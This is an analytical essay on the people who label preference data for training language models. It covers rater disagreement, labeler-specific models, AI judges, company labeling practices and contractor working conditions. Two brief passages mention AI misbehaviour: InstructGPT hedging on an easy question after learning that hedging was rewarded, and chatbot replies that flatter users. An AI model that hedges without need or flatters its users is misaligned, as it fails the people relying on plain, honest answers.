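Emotional awareness was scored as 0 or 1, so a difference of 0.049 means about five more replies in a hundred counted as emotionally aware. Toxicity was scored from 0 to 1. All three differences were statistically significant, and training on one quality did not significantly change the group difference in the other.

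In each case, the model trained on the harsher group's ratings scored better. Strictness alone doesn't change which reply in a pair gets the higher rating, so for the models to differ, the groups must have ranked the replies differently or rated different replies.

The two models may well have learned largely from different replies. Each participant rated five replies drawn at random, so the study's 138 Black participants gave at most 690 ratings for emotional awareness. If the white sample was the same size, each set of ratings would cover about a third of the 1,761 replies, and only about a third of the replies in one set would also be in the other. The agreement among seven models doesn't remove this problem, since all seven trained on the same two sets.

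A better test would split the raters at random, train a model on each half, and measure how much the two models differ. Orlikowski and colleagues ran a similar check with random groups. Ali and colleagues compared only real groups, so their result shows that changing the people and the replies together changes the model, but not how much of the change comes from the people.

#### One judge for every group

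The choice of GPT-4o-mini as judge also matters. Two experts checked its scores on 50 replies and agreed with them 85% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Random scoring mistakes would mostly average out over many replies, but the differences between groups are small enough that a slight, consistent bias in the scores could produce them.

The study starts from the premise that groups disagree about what counts as toxic or emotionally aware, yet it used only GPT-4o-mini to judge which trained model was better on both. GPT-4o-mini gave a model trained on Black participants' feedback a lower score for emotional awareness, but Black participants might have scored it higher. Asking people from each group to judge both models would show whether training on a group's feedback produces replies that the group prefers, which is what matters if the purpose is to serve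 different people.

### Keeping, averaging or outvoting disagreement

Ali and colleagues also varied how they turned several ratings of one reply into training data. The middle column below is a rough count of the ratings behind each training set, based on their description of the methods and the 85% disagreement rate.

| Method | Ratings kept | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
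| Average, rounded to the nearest point | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote, ties broken at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater's answer | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | about 260 | −0.039 |

The paper concludes that keeping disagreement reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and that dissenting ratings contain information about safety. The amount of data could also explain the result, because keeping every rating provides three times as many ratings as a majority vote and about twenty times as many as full consensus. The consensus result in particular may show only that 260 ratings are too few.

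Averaging, voting and taking one rater's answer all leave one rating per reply, so the fairest comparison is among those three. Averaging did clearly better than the other two and almost as well as keeping every rating. This suggests that the amount of data isn't the whole explanation, but it also undermines the claim about dissent, because averaging doesn't preserve dissent either. It turns ratings of 1, 1 and 4 into a 2, which doesn't show that the raters disagreed.

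Majority voting may have done badly because there was often no majority. Three raters choosing among five answers can easily all differ, and the method then picks one at random. This would happen 48% of the time if answers were spread evenly over the scale. Real answers cluster more than that, but the near-identical results for voting and for using one rater's answer fit this explanation. Three labelers choosing between two summaries always produce a majority, so the 53% shouldn't be applied to summaries.

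The experiment on rating scales has a similar limit. The five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, a three-point scale by 0.225 and a yes-or-no scale by 0.198. However, nobody answered on the shorter scales. Ali and colleagues created them by merging the five-point answers, and for the yes-or-no version they dropped everyone who had answered "neutral". The result shows that discarding detail after collecting it makes the reduction in toxicity smaller. People given only two options might give different answers from the merged ones.

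In the last experiment, training on toxicity and emotional awareness together reduced toxicity by 0.159 with DPO and by 0.020 with GRPO, a method that has the model write several replies and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The difference of 0.139 is four times the difference between models trained on women's and men's feedback. The training method may have had the larger effect only in this study, because its models had no safety training and their toxicity could therefore fall a long way. For a team with similar models, the training method would deserve at least as much attention as the mix of raters.

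### Models that predict each labeler

If pooling everyone's labels loses information, a natural next step is to train a model with the labeler's identity attached to each choice. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain who is worst served by a model trained without those identities.

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* proves that a pooled model's predictions are always further from the minority's preferences than from the majority's, and that the gap grows with the size of the majority. Suppose 80% of labelers choose the fuller summary 90% of the time and the other 20% choose it 10% of the time. The pooled model predicts that a labeler will choose it 74% of the time, which is 16 percentage points too low for the majority and 64 too high for the minority.

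Li and colleagues give the language model a learned description of each user, which combines a shared part with a personal adjustment. A new user gets only the shared part. They report that the resulting models matched individual preferences better than models trained with standard RLHF, on two tasks with simulated preferences and one with conversations from 1,500 real people.

Summaries have had less attention. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) describes personal reward models for the TL;DR comparisons, but only for the five labelers who made the most comparisons. Five contractors who all passed OpenAI's screening are a poor sample for finding differences in taste. *TIGER* (2026) trains a separate 27-billion-parameter reward model on each researcher's own ratings of research ideas. Training a model of that size for each labeler would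 be an expensive way to learn a preference such as summary length.

An easier option is to give the reward model the name of the community a text comes from. *ComPO* (2024) compares reward models that are given the name of the Reddit forum with others that aren't. On some datasets, the name barely improved overall accuracy but still helped in most forums. The TL;DR posts also come from named forums, so the same test would be easy to run on them.

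A pooled model has much room for improvement when people haven't been trained to agree. In *PEBS* (2026), a reward model trained on the choices of 1,113 people in the PRISM dataset predicted the choices of 278 other people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A much smaller model did only about three points worse, which suggests that more computing power alone won't close the gap. A reward model that Google researchers trained on OpenAI's summary comparisons reached 79%. The tasks differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the higher accuracy is that OpenAI had spent months teaching its labelers a common standard.

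#### People with unusual opinions

Labeler-specific models are least accurate for people with unusual opinions, the people they should help most. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 prediction methods on 46 datasets of ratings, on subjects such as hate speech, politeness and humour, though none concerned summaries. For each person, they measured how often others rated the same text differently and how well each method predicted that person's ratings when it hadn't been given them.

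Prediction error was higher for people who disagreed more with others. For each additional standard deviation of disagreement, the squared error rose by 0.025 of the squared range of the scale (95% interval 0.016 to 0.033), or 250 on a scale from 0 to 100. If a method's typical error was 20 points for an average person, it would be about 25 for someone whose disagreement was one standard deviation higher. The pattern held when the researchers left out any one family of methods.

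This effect may come from careless labeling rather than a bias in the methods against minority tastes. A person who clicks at random also often disagrees with the other labelers, and no method can predict random clicks. The effect matters much less if it comes mostly from carelessness.

Lowmanstone and colleagues had also expected the methods to do worse on people who had rated fewer texts, but they found no significant relationship. More data about a person could still help, because they compared people who had rated different amounts and didn't test the effect of removing anyone's ratings. Prolific raters may differ from others in ways that hide any benefit.

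One suggestion for teams that want accurate predictions is to use guidelines that increase agreement among labelers. Such guidelines would probably make predictions more accurate, but partly by suppressing the differences that a labeler-specific model is meant to learn.

### Replacing the labelers with a model

A team can also avoid disagreement among human labelers by having a language model compare the summaries instead, as in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) ran the main test on summaries in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Their models are now old, but the experiment is still useful because they trained one policy on people's labels and another on a model's labels for the same summaries.

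The labeling model was Google's PaLM 2 Large. It received a Reddit post, two summaries of the post, and instructions like those for human labelers. It first explained which summary was better in coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The researchers then recorded the probabilities it gave to answering "1" and "2", repeated the process with the summaries in the other order, and averaged the results. They used the averaged probabilities as labels to train a reward model.

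| Comparison, judged by people | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against imitation only | 71% | 59% |
| Human labels against imitation only | 73% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% |

Models trained on AI labels wrote summaries as popular as those from models trained on human labels, and the researchers estimated that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much. Training on both kinds of label together was no better than training on human labels alone.

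Two equally popular policies may have learned different preferences. Each can win half of their comparisons by pleasing different readers, and the win rate can't show whether that happened. When Lee and colleagues read the summaries, they noticed that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as the author's age. The policy trained on AI labels wrote more run-on sentences and sometimes ended with "How do I get over this?" when the post didn't include that question. These were impressions, and a blind comparison of 70 examples found no significant difference.

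PaLM 2 Large matched the human labels 78% of the time. The researchers compare this with the 73% to 77% agreement among people in OpenAI's project, but their test included only comparisons where the human labeler was confident. People also agree more on such comparisons, so the model may not have matched human performance.

The results also cast doubt on reward-model accuracy as a measure of success. The reward model trained on human labels predicted people's choices 79.3% of the time and the one trained on AI labels 74.2%, yet people liked the resulting policies equally well. In another test, the more accurate reward model produced the less popular policy. Gooding and Mansoor's ranking of training sets by accuracy might therefore not hold for the final summaries.

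### Who decides when a model does the labeling

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, giving the AI labeler detailed instructions made surprisingly little difference. PaLM 2 Large's choices matched people's 76.1% of the time when it was asked little more than which summary was better, and 77.4% with detailed criteria. The gap is about the size of the margin of error. Adding eight worked examples lowered the rate to 69.8%. The model was evidently applying some standard for a good summary even without written criteria.

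In a simpler version, the labeling model scored each summary from 1 to 10 during training, with no reward model in between. People preferred the resulting policy to the imitation-trained one 74% of the time. The labeling model's instructions described it as an expert rater and defined 1 as awful and 10 as perfect. They listed no qualities of a good summary, so the standard came almost entirely from the people and data that had shaped the model. If earlier labelers helped train such a model, their preferences can pass to the new policy even if they label nothing for it.

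The order in which two summaries appear also affects AI labelers' choices. When the researchers swapped the order, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, nearly always the first. The smallest version did so in 56% of cases, nearly always choosing the second. Asking once in each order and averaging the answers removes much of this bias.

Other biases are harder to correct. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three people marked about 20% of facts about a user as relevant to a request, while AI judges marked 40% to 60%. The people rated the quality of personalised replies 3.2 on average and Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, rated it 4.0, with a correlation of only 0.38 between their ratings. The weak correlation is more worrying than the model's higher average because it means the model often ranked the replies differently.

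By 2025, reviews such as *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) described AI feedback as a way to supplement or replace human labels. Some recent projects use a judging model's scores directly as the reward. In *Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context* (2026), which is about answering questions, a judge scores each answer from 0 to 2 on each of several criteria specific to the user. The reward is the average of these scores, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

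With this kind of scoring, the list of criteria can decide what labelers used to argue about. Suppose a judge scores the two summaries of the roommate post as follows:

| | Coverage | Brevity | Includes the author's question | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Summary B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.83 |

Summary B wins when the criterion about the question is included. If the team deletes that criterion, both summaries score 0.75. If it then counts coverage twice, A wins by 0.83 to 0.67. A one-line change like this would have the same effect on every similar post in the training data, whereas replacing one of OpenAI's 80 contractors would have changed only about one label in 80.

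Outsiders can read the list and object to it, as they can with any written standard. But the list doesn't define good coverage, so that judgment depends on the judging model's own standard.

Labels from a model judge also don't record how readers disagree. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.6, that number measures one model's uncertainty, not the share of readers who prefer A. The uncertainty may be high when readers all agree and low when they are evenly divided, so a developer who wants to know how readers divide still has to ask them.

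People often still check the AI judge's work. For *PRISM* (2026), a paper about language models' internal activity that is unrelated to the dataset of the same name, members of a related research lab labeled examples to calibrate the scoring criteria and the AI judge. They were familiar with this kind of evaluation and did the labeling as part of their jobs. Colleagues like these are a sensible choice for finding a judge's mistakes, but they may be as unrepresentative of a summary's readers as any group of contractors when they decide how much detail it needs. The judge will then apply their standard to every text it scores.

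## What is known about the labelers behind commercial chatbots

Summarizing is one of many tasks that chatbots do. Requests for summaries made up 4.2% of the customer prompts in OpenAI's comparison data for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI therefore chose its labelers mainly for their skill at other tasks, although they judged summaries too.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each described their labelers in some detail in 2022 or 2023. Most of what outsiders have learned since then comes from leaked documents, interviews with contractors and a union survey.

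### InstructGPT: labelers who passed a test of agreement

For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. These labelers would see whatever OpenAI's customers typed, including violent, sexual and political text, so the team screened applicants in four ways:

- Applicants flagged sensitive text, and the researchers measured how often they agreed with the researchers' own flags.
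- They ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers again measured agreement.
- They wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
- They listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The rough pass marks were 75% agreement on the first two tests and 6 out of 7 on the third. The fourth test asked applicants which topics they knew about, because OpenAI wanted a varied team but couldn't legally hire contractors based on their background.

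A 75% pass mark for ranking is high. In the 2020 summary project, labelers whom OpenAI had already trained agreed with researchers about 73% to 77% of the time. The tasks differ, but applicants for InstructGPT labeling work had to start at roughly that level. The test would have excluded careless people as well as careful people who ranked answers by a different standard.

The screened labelers agreed with each other less often than a second group, which came from the same vendors but was not screened. Two screened labelers made the same choice 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points), compared with 77.3% (±1.3 points) for two labelers in the second group, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. The second group produced no training data and mostly tested the finished models, so it may have judged easier comparisons, in which one answer was clearly better.

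Ouyang and colleagues also tested how well a reward model predicts the choices of labelers it wasn't trained on. They split their labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so about an eighth of the models' gain over guessing (2.8 of 22.4 points) applied only to the labelers they were trained on.

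That is a small loss, but the replacement labelers in the test worked for the same company under the same instructions. The test can't show how well the reward model would predict the choices of customers, or of applicants who failed the screening.

One labeler's taste could still matter a lot on a single prompt. Labelers ranked between four and nine answers, and the team split each ranking into all possible pairs, 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. For cost reasons, most comparisons were judged by only one labeler each. If that labeler liked short answers, all 36 pairs from a nine-answer ranking would reflect that preference.

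#### Who they were and what OpenAI told them

Nineteen labelers answered an anonymous survey. About three quarters were under 35 and nearly 90% had a degree. Just over half described themselves as Southeast Asian and about a third as White. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, though 22% is only about four people.

Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests. They say the second ordering reflects what they really cared about. Labels from the two stages therefore reflect different standards, even when the same person made them.

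The test instructions were mostly prescriptive, such as the rule that a summary should use only information from its source. For borderline cases, though, they suggested that labelers consider which output they would rather receive from an assistant. This is close to a descriptive question, so two labelers could follow every rule and still answer it differently.

Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to reward answers that admit uncertainty, which seems to have made InstructGPT hedge on easy questions. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. They suspect that labelers rewarded hedging and the reward model learned to do the same, but they didn't test this by retraining the model without the instruction.

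"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, names three groups whose preferences shaped the model: the labelers, the researchers who wrote the labelers' instructions, and the customers whose prompts were used. Many of those customers had come from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, so the prompts leaned towards the company's own network. The paper does not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

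### Anthropic: labelers who used their own judgement

Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by Bai and colleagues. The researchers largely left workers to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Workers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn, and they chose the more helpful and honest one to continue with. In separate sessions, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two.

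Most of the data came from Americans on Mechanical Turk. The researchers reviewed the 20 or so most prolific workers, who had produced roughly 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and writing was easier to check than judgment. They banned a few workers for very poor work but never filtered anyone for disagreeing with the researchers.

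Bai and colleagues measured agreement afterwards and found that workers matched Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, which they called poor compared with OpenAI's projects. They had hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

The 2020 project's simple model of error gives a rough estimate of that trade. If every comparison has a right answer and researchers find it 83% of the time, then workers who match the researchers 63% of the time are right about 70% of the time. A majority vote of five such workers would be right about 84% of the time, roughly as accurate as one of OpenAI's 2020 labelers.

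But voting only corrects mistakes, and the 63% may also reflect workers who wanted something different from a chatbot than the researchers did. It is hard to tell mistakes from differences in preference because workers wrote their own prompts and so mostly judged different conversations.

There is some evidence that workers missed errors they could easily have caught. They often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work, which they could have discovered by clicking. The researchers had told them that lying isn't helpful but hadn't expected them to check many facts. A labeler comparing summaries can make the same mistake by rewarding a plausible detail without checking whether it appears in the post.

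Anthropic gave its labelers more freedom but relied on a small group, all of them in the United States. If 20 people make 80% of the choices, each makes 4% on average, compared with a little over 1% for each of the 80 contractors in OpenAI's 2020 project.

In Coyne's reading, Anthropic treats labelers as a source of evidence, while OpenAI treats them as an extension of its researchers. Coyne groups DeepMind's early work with Anthropic's because DeepMind asked labelers whether a reply broke specific rules, such as the one against offering financial advice. Someone still has to write the rules, but such questions leave less room for taste than "which is more helpful?"

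### Llama 2: tests of reading, writing and judgement

Meta's July 2023 account of Llama 2 describes a longer entrance test than either of these. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) quotes it in a survey of what five companies have published about their training. Applicants answered questions on grammar, reading comprehension and sensitive topics, graded sample answers, and wrote their own. Meta checked that their judgements matched its quality criteria and its guidelines on sensitive topics. Chalkidis points out that Meta may have tested only the people who wrote example answers, not those who compared answers. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons but didn't report how many people made them, or anything about their backgrounds.

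Meta did use a kind of information that most projects discard. Labelers marked whether their chosen reply was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better, and a larger preference added a larger margin, m, to the reward model's loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{other}) - m\big)$$

Suppose three of four labelers choose Summary A of the roommate post and call it much better, while the fourth chooses Summary B and calls it only slightly better. If we give the first three choices an invented margin of 1 and the fourth a margin of 0, the loss is lowest when A scores about 1.9 points more than B, instead of 1.1 without margins. Margins give strong preferences more weight than weak ones, but they depend on how labelers describe their preferences. A labeler who calls every choice "significantly better" will influence the scores more than one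 who has equally strong opinions but uses the phrase less often.

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers | About 40 | About 20 made roughly 80% of the data | Not reported |
| Main test | Agreement with researchers, handling of sensitive text | Quality of the workers' own writing | Reading, writing and fit with Meta's guidelines |
| Agreement with researchers | 75% as a rough pass mark | About 63%, measured afterwards | Not reported |
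| Who defined a good answer | Mostly OpenAI | Mostly the workers | Mostly Meta |

Nobody has trained the same model on labels from both approaches, so it's unclear which gives better chatbots. OpenAI's approach looks safer for accuracy in summaries, because a labeler who accepts invented details is wrong whatever their taste. The case for it is weaker on length and detail, where the company's preference is only one among many. Anthropic's approach leaves room for other preferences, but to learn what readers like, a team would need far more than 20 prolific workers, all judging the same texts.

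### What companies stopped publishing

Chalkidis read the public documents for six families of models (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) and graded how well they answered ten questions, including how the company hires, selects and prepares labelers. Only GPT, Claude and Llama scored well, and only in their early reports. Later reports left out some or all of this information.

OpenAI published nothing further about its labelers with GPT-4 or later models. In its Claude 3 report, Anthropic said only that several outside platforms manage its data workers, who choose between outputs, rate them and test for weaknesses. Google wrote that it considers diversity of gender, age and race for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", without saying whether these include comparing outputs. For Gemma and Qwen, Chalkidis found no information on hiring or training.

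*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites this survey as evidence that developers of major models virtually stopped reporting on labelers after 2022. That date is slightly early, since Meta described its tests in 2023. Chalkidis also mistakes the 53% of InstructGPT's respondents who described their ethnicity as Southeast Asian for people living in Southeast Asia. The grades are one person's judgement, but the decline doesn't depend on fine grading, because many of the later documents omit the information being graded.

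Chalkidis suggests several reasons why companies disclose little about how they use human judgements. They may want to keep their methods from competitors. Their reports now concentrate on reasoning and new abilities, and there may be little new to say about collecting comparisons. Companies also rely more on labels and text generated by models. The reports on Claude 4 and GPT-5 don't explain how the companies used human judgements, or whether they used any.

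Those reports didn't show whether labelers had become unimportant or the companies had merely stopped mentioning them. The survey ends with GPT-5, from August 2025, so it doesn't cover the models of 2026. Reporting from 2026 resolves the question for OpenAI, which still employs labelers in large numbers.

### Project Lily

In September 2026, the technology news site 404 Media published leaked material about contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) draws on instruction guides, internal chat channels, the rating system, users' prompts and an interview with someone who works on them. Hundreds of people do this work for OpenAI. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

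A contractor reads the user's prompt, writes a summary of what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several replies. According to one guide, replies should be "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Contractors also mark down replies that flatter the user or make ChatGPT sound like a person.

The second step could help explain disagreements. Suppose a user pastes in the post about the dented car and writes "help me with this". One contractor might think the user wants a summary and another that the user wants advice, and their written interpretations would show the difference. If both wrote "wants a short summary" but preferred different replies, the cause would more likely be a difference in taste or a mistake. Cox does not say whether OpenAI uses the interpretations this way.

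"Appropriately warm" doesn't settle, for example, whether opening a summary with sympathy about the car is warmth or padding. The guides may well answer this in passages Cox doesn't quote.

Contractors sometimes have information that the labelers of 2020 lacked. Some prompts appear below a summary of how the user has used ChatGPT before, which in some cases includes the part of the world where they may live. This could help a contractor judge how much detail the user wants, but it also reduces the user's privacy. Some users had asked ChatGPT in their prompts not to share the content. OpenAI removes usernames and runs conversations through a filter meant to delete personal information, but acknowledges that some gets through.

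The leaked guides are strong evidence of what OpenAI asks contractors to do, but much weaker evidence of what their ratings look like. Cox reports no agreement rates and doesn't describe how OpenAI screens contractors or combines their ratings.

### Unclear targets and short deadlines

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, is the fullest account of the work from the labelers' side. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. Respondents worked for 28 vendors, with the largest groups at Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. The union announced the results on 30 September 2025 (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025).

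Only 14% of the labelers thought their employer had made the standards for keeping their job completely clear. Half called them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. Some had tasks rejected without an explanation, so they couldn't learn from the rejection. In OpenAI's 2020 project, by contrast, researchers showed labelers which of their choices the researchers disagreed with and discussed the reasons.

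One GlobalLogic worker described a 97% accuracy target, based on guidelines that didn't cover many of the replies workers had to rate. A worker held to that target when comparing summaries has to guess what the reviewer will choose and give that answer, since OpenAI's own researchers agreed with each other on such comparisons 73% of the time, and about 95% after discussion. The target may suit fact-checking. A former worker at Outlier, owned by Scale AI, complained that the projects were "subjective but they like to say it is objective".

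About 69% of respondents had target times for their tasks, and more than half of these felt that the times were often too short to work accurately. Some interviewees reported losing pay if they ran over. One former Outlier worker described getting five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. Reading two 500-word replies at 240 words a minute takes just over four minutes, which would leave less than a minute of those five to check facts and compare the replies. Hosking and colleagues found that people miss many errors in confidently worded text, and hurrying them would probably make this worse.

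Training was often inadequate as well. Only 15% of respondents called theirs highly effective, and 36% called it ineffective. The survey's summary reports that 87% "regularly" get tasks for which they lack adequate training, but this seems to count everyone except the 13% who answered "never". In the detailed figures, 46% got such tasks every week and another 37% at least once a month. Respondents had been with their current employer for a median of one year, so even good training may not be used for long.

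These percentages don't represent labelers in general. The organisers tested the questions on union members and recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted workers with complaints. Respondents also included content moderators and people who rate search results. The interviews are more useful because they describe specific practices, such as not paying workers when tasks overrun, that a vendor could confirm or deny.

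OpenAI's own survey of its InstructGPT labelers was much more positive. All 19 respondents said the instructions were clear, and about 90% said the pay was fair. The survey was voluntary, and the company paying the labelers ran it. The two surveys show how much the results depend on which labelers answer and who asks them. They cover different jobs, so they aren't evidence that conditions got worse.

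*Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP news story in Dawn, cites the sociologist Antonio Casilli, who interviewed online workers from 30 countries. He found that labelers are generally between 18 and 30, live mostly in low-wage countries and earn little for their level of education. The story also describes growing demand for specialists, with Outlier offering biologists and programmers $30 to $50 an hour.

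Specialists should be better at noticing errors in summaries of technical material, but companies may not assign them to that work. One worker with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that people recruited for their expertise ended up on the same tasks as everyone else.

### Labelers who use a chatbot

A labeler under time pressure can ask a chatbot for the answer. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West had workers on Mechanical Turk summarise research paper abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystrokes and a program trained to recognise machine-written text. The share could be quite different among people who compare summaries, because these workers were writing them, and the task was ideal for a chatbot.

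Some contractors who train OpenAI's models have also used AI to do the work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors, two of whom said that people had lost their jobs for this. One admitted doing it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, told 404 Media that its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches. Another contractor said that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, but nobody has published a count.

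The leaked rules for reviewers, who check other contractors' work, ban AI detectors as unreliable. Reviewers instead look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work, and judge the overall pattern. They must not tell a contractor what made them suspicious, because that would help people hide their use of AI.

Reviewers who judge by pattern can wrongly flag honest contractors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 contractors use AI, and reviewers flag 80 of them along with 45 (5%) of the other 900. More than a third of the 125 people flagged will have done nothing wrong. The real error rates are unknown, and contractors who can't find out why they were flagged will struggle to contest it.

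Reviewers can look for signs of chatbot use in the words and punctuation of written critiques, but a choice between two summaries contains neither. A contractor who copies a chatbot's choice and waits a minute before clicking would be very hard to catch.

Such copying would raise agreement rates and so look like good work. Suppose people agree with each other 72% of the time, and a chatbot agrees with them equally often. If 40% of labelers secretly submit that chatbot's choices, the agreement rate rises to about 76%, because the copied choices always match each other. The rise would look like the result of better training, even though the data would contain fewer human preferences. The labels might still be usable, given how well AI labels did in Lee and colleagues' experiment, but the team would be paying human rates for them and mistaking them for evidence about people.

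Cox also interviewed a fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies and sometimes chose at random or picked the worst reply on purpose. A few people doing this would have a limited effect. If 75 of 100 labelers prefer Summary A, its lead in the reward model should be about 1.1 points. The lead falls to about 0.97 if ten of the 100 choose at random, and to 0.85 if those ten reverse their real choices instead. Summary A still scores higher in both cases. Sabotage would matter more where honest labelers are almost evenly split, or where a single person judges each item.

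### What a public record could contain

Researchers have proposed several standard records that would let outsiders see where labels came from. Datasheets, which Gebru and colleagues introduced in 2018, explain why a team made a dataset, what it contains, how the team collected it and what it is fit for. Bender and Friedman's data statements, from the same year, are for language data and describe both the people who wrote the texts and the people who labeled them. For summaries these are different groups, such as Reddit users and contractors. CrowdWorkSheets, which Díaz and colleagues proposed in 2022, covers labeling in more detail, including how a team worded the task, chose and paid its labelers, and handled their disagreements.

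Xu and colleagues also want developers to release each labeler's choices. Their example is HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated chatbot replies that at first contained only average scores and now includes individual ratings. They argue that individual choices let other researchers study why labelers disagreed and when they had no real preference. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) adds that workers are well placed to notice problems in a dataset, such as groups it leaves out, though teams have rarely asked them.

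Here is a short record for an invented project on forum posts.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Train a model to summarise posts for people deciding whether to open them |
| Labelers | 48 people from 130 applicants; the ten busiest made 35% of the comparisons |
| Selection | 52 applicants failed a test of finding factual errors; 30 withdrew; we rejected nobody for preferring longer or shorter summaries |
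| Instructions | Version 3, attached in full. If a post asks for advice, the summary must include the question. Labelers decide how much other detail it needs |
| Practice | 40 comparisons with our explanations; we chose the fuller summary in 21 |
| Pay and time | Hourly pay, no time limit; median of 2.5 minutes per comparison |
| Repeated judgements | Five people judged each of 2,000 pairs; for 500 pairs, one of them judged again a month later |
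| Agreement with researchers | 71% before practice and 76% after, for the same 48 people |
| Agreement among labelers | 74% between two people; 86% between one person's first and second choices |
| Combining labels | We kept every choice and took no majority votes |
| Use of AI | Forbidden; we removed three further people and deleted their 900 comparisons |
| Comments from labelers | Several found the rule about advice hard to apply to posts that only complain |
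| Known gaps | Nobody over 65; few labelers use forums themselves |

Several of these entries supply information missing from OpenAI's published figures. Both rates of agreement with researchers come from the same labelers, so the rate rose because their choices changed, not because those who disagreed were dismissed. The entry on practice makes it less likely that labelers simply learned to pick the fuller summary.

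Labelers match their own earlier choices 12 percentage points more often than they match a colleague's, which suggests that some of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. They might also match themselves more often because they remember their first answers, but that is less likely after a month.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Releasing data on individual labelers can reveal who they are. In the InstructGPT survey, several nationalities had one respondent each. If OpenAI had released every choice with the labeler's nationality attached, colleagues could have identified the only Zimbabwean or Uruguayan on the team and seen all of that person's choices, including those on political or sexual topics.

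Identifying each labeler only by a random number avoids most of the privacy risk. Readers can still see which labelers prefer shorter summaries and how consistently. In Orlikowski and colleagues' experiments, such a number predicted people's ratings much better than their age, gender, race and education did. A team can publish labelers' backgrounds separately, as totals for the whole group. Some risk remains because written comments can reveal who someone is, and labelers should know before they start that their choices will be public.

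The users' privacy is harder to protect. Nobody should publish Project Lily's conversations, and filtering them first would not be enough, since the filter already lets some personal details through to contractors. OpenAI could still release its rating guides, the number of contractors and their agreement rates without revealing anything about users. Privacy is less of an objection for projects like the 2020 summarization project, because the Reddit posts in its TL;DR dataset were already public.

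Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Meta paid for 1.4 million comparisons, which a competitor could train on for free if Meta published them. Publishing the items that secretly test labelers, or the signs that reviewers look for, would make cheating easier. These are fair reasons to withhold the full data and the checks, but weaker reasons to withhold the instructions or a description of the labelers. Those would help a competitor less, and they matter more to a reader who wants to know whose idea of a good summary the model learned. OpenAI published its instructions for both the 2020 project and InstructGPT.

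Bai and colleagues objected to this kind of secrecy in 2022, arguing that developers should keep data meant to make models safe separate from commercial data and share it openly. Anthropic released about 160,000 of its comparisons. They also suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could collect comparisons for everyone to use, which would avoid exposing customers' conversations or giving away one company's investment. But unless companies trained on the shared data, people would still not know who had judged the answers used to train their chatbots.
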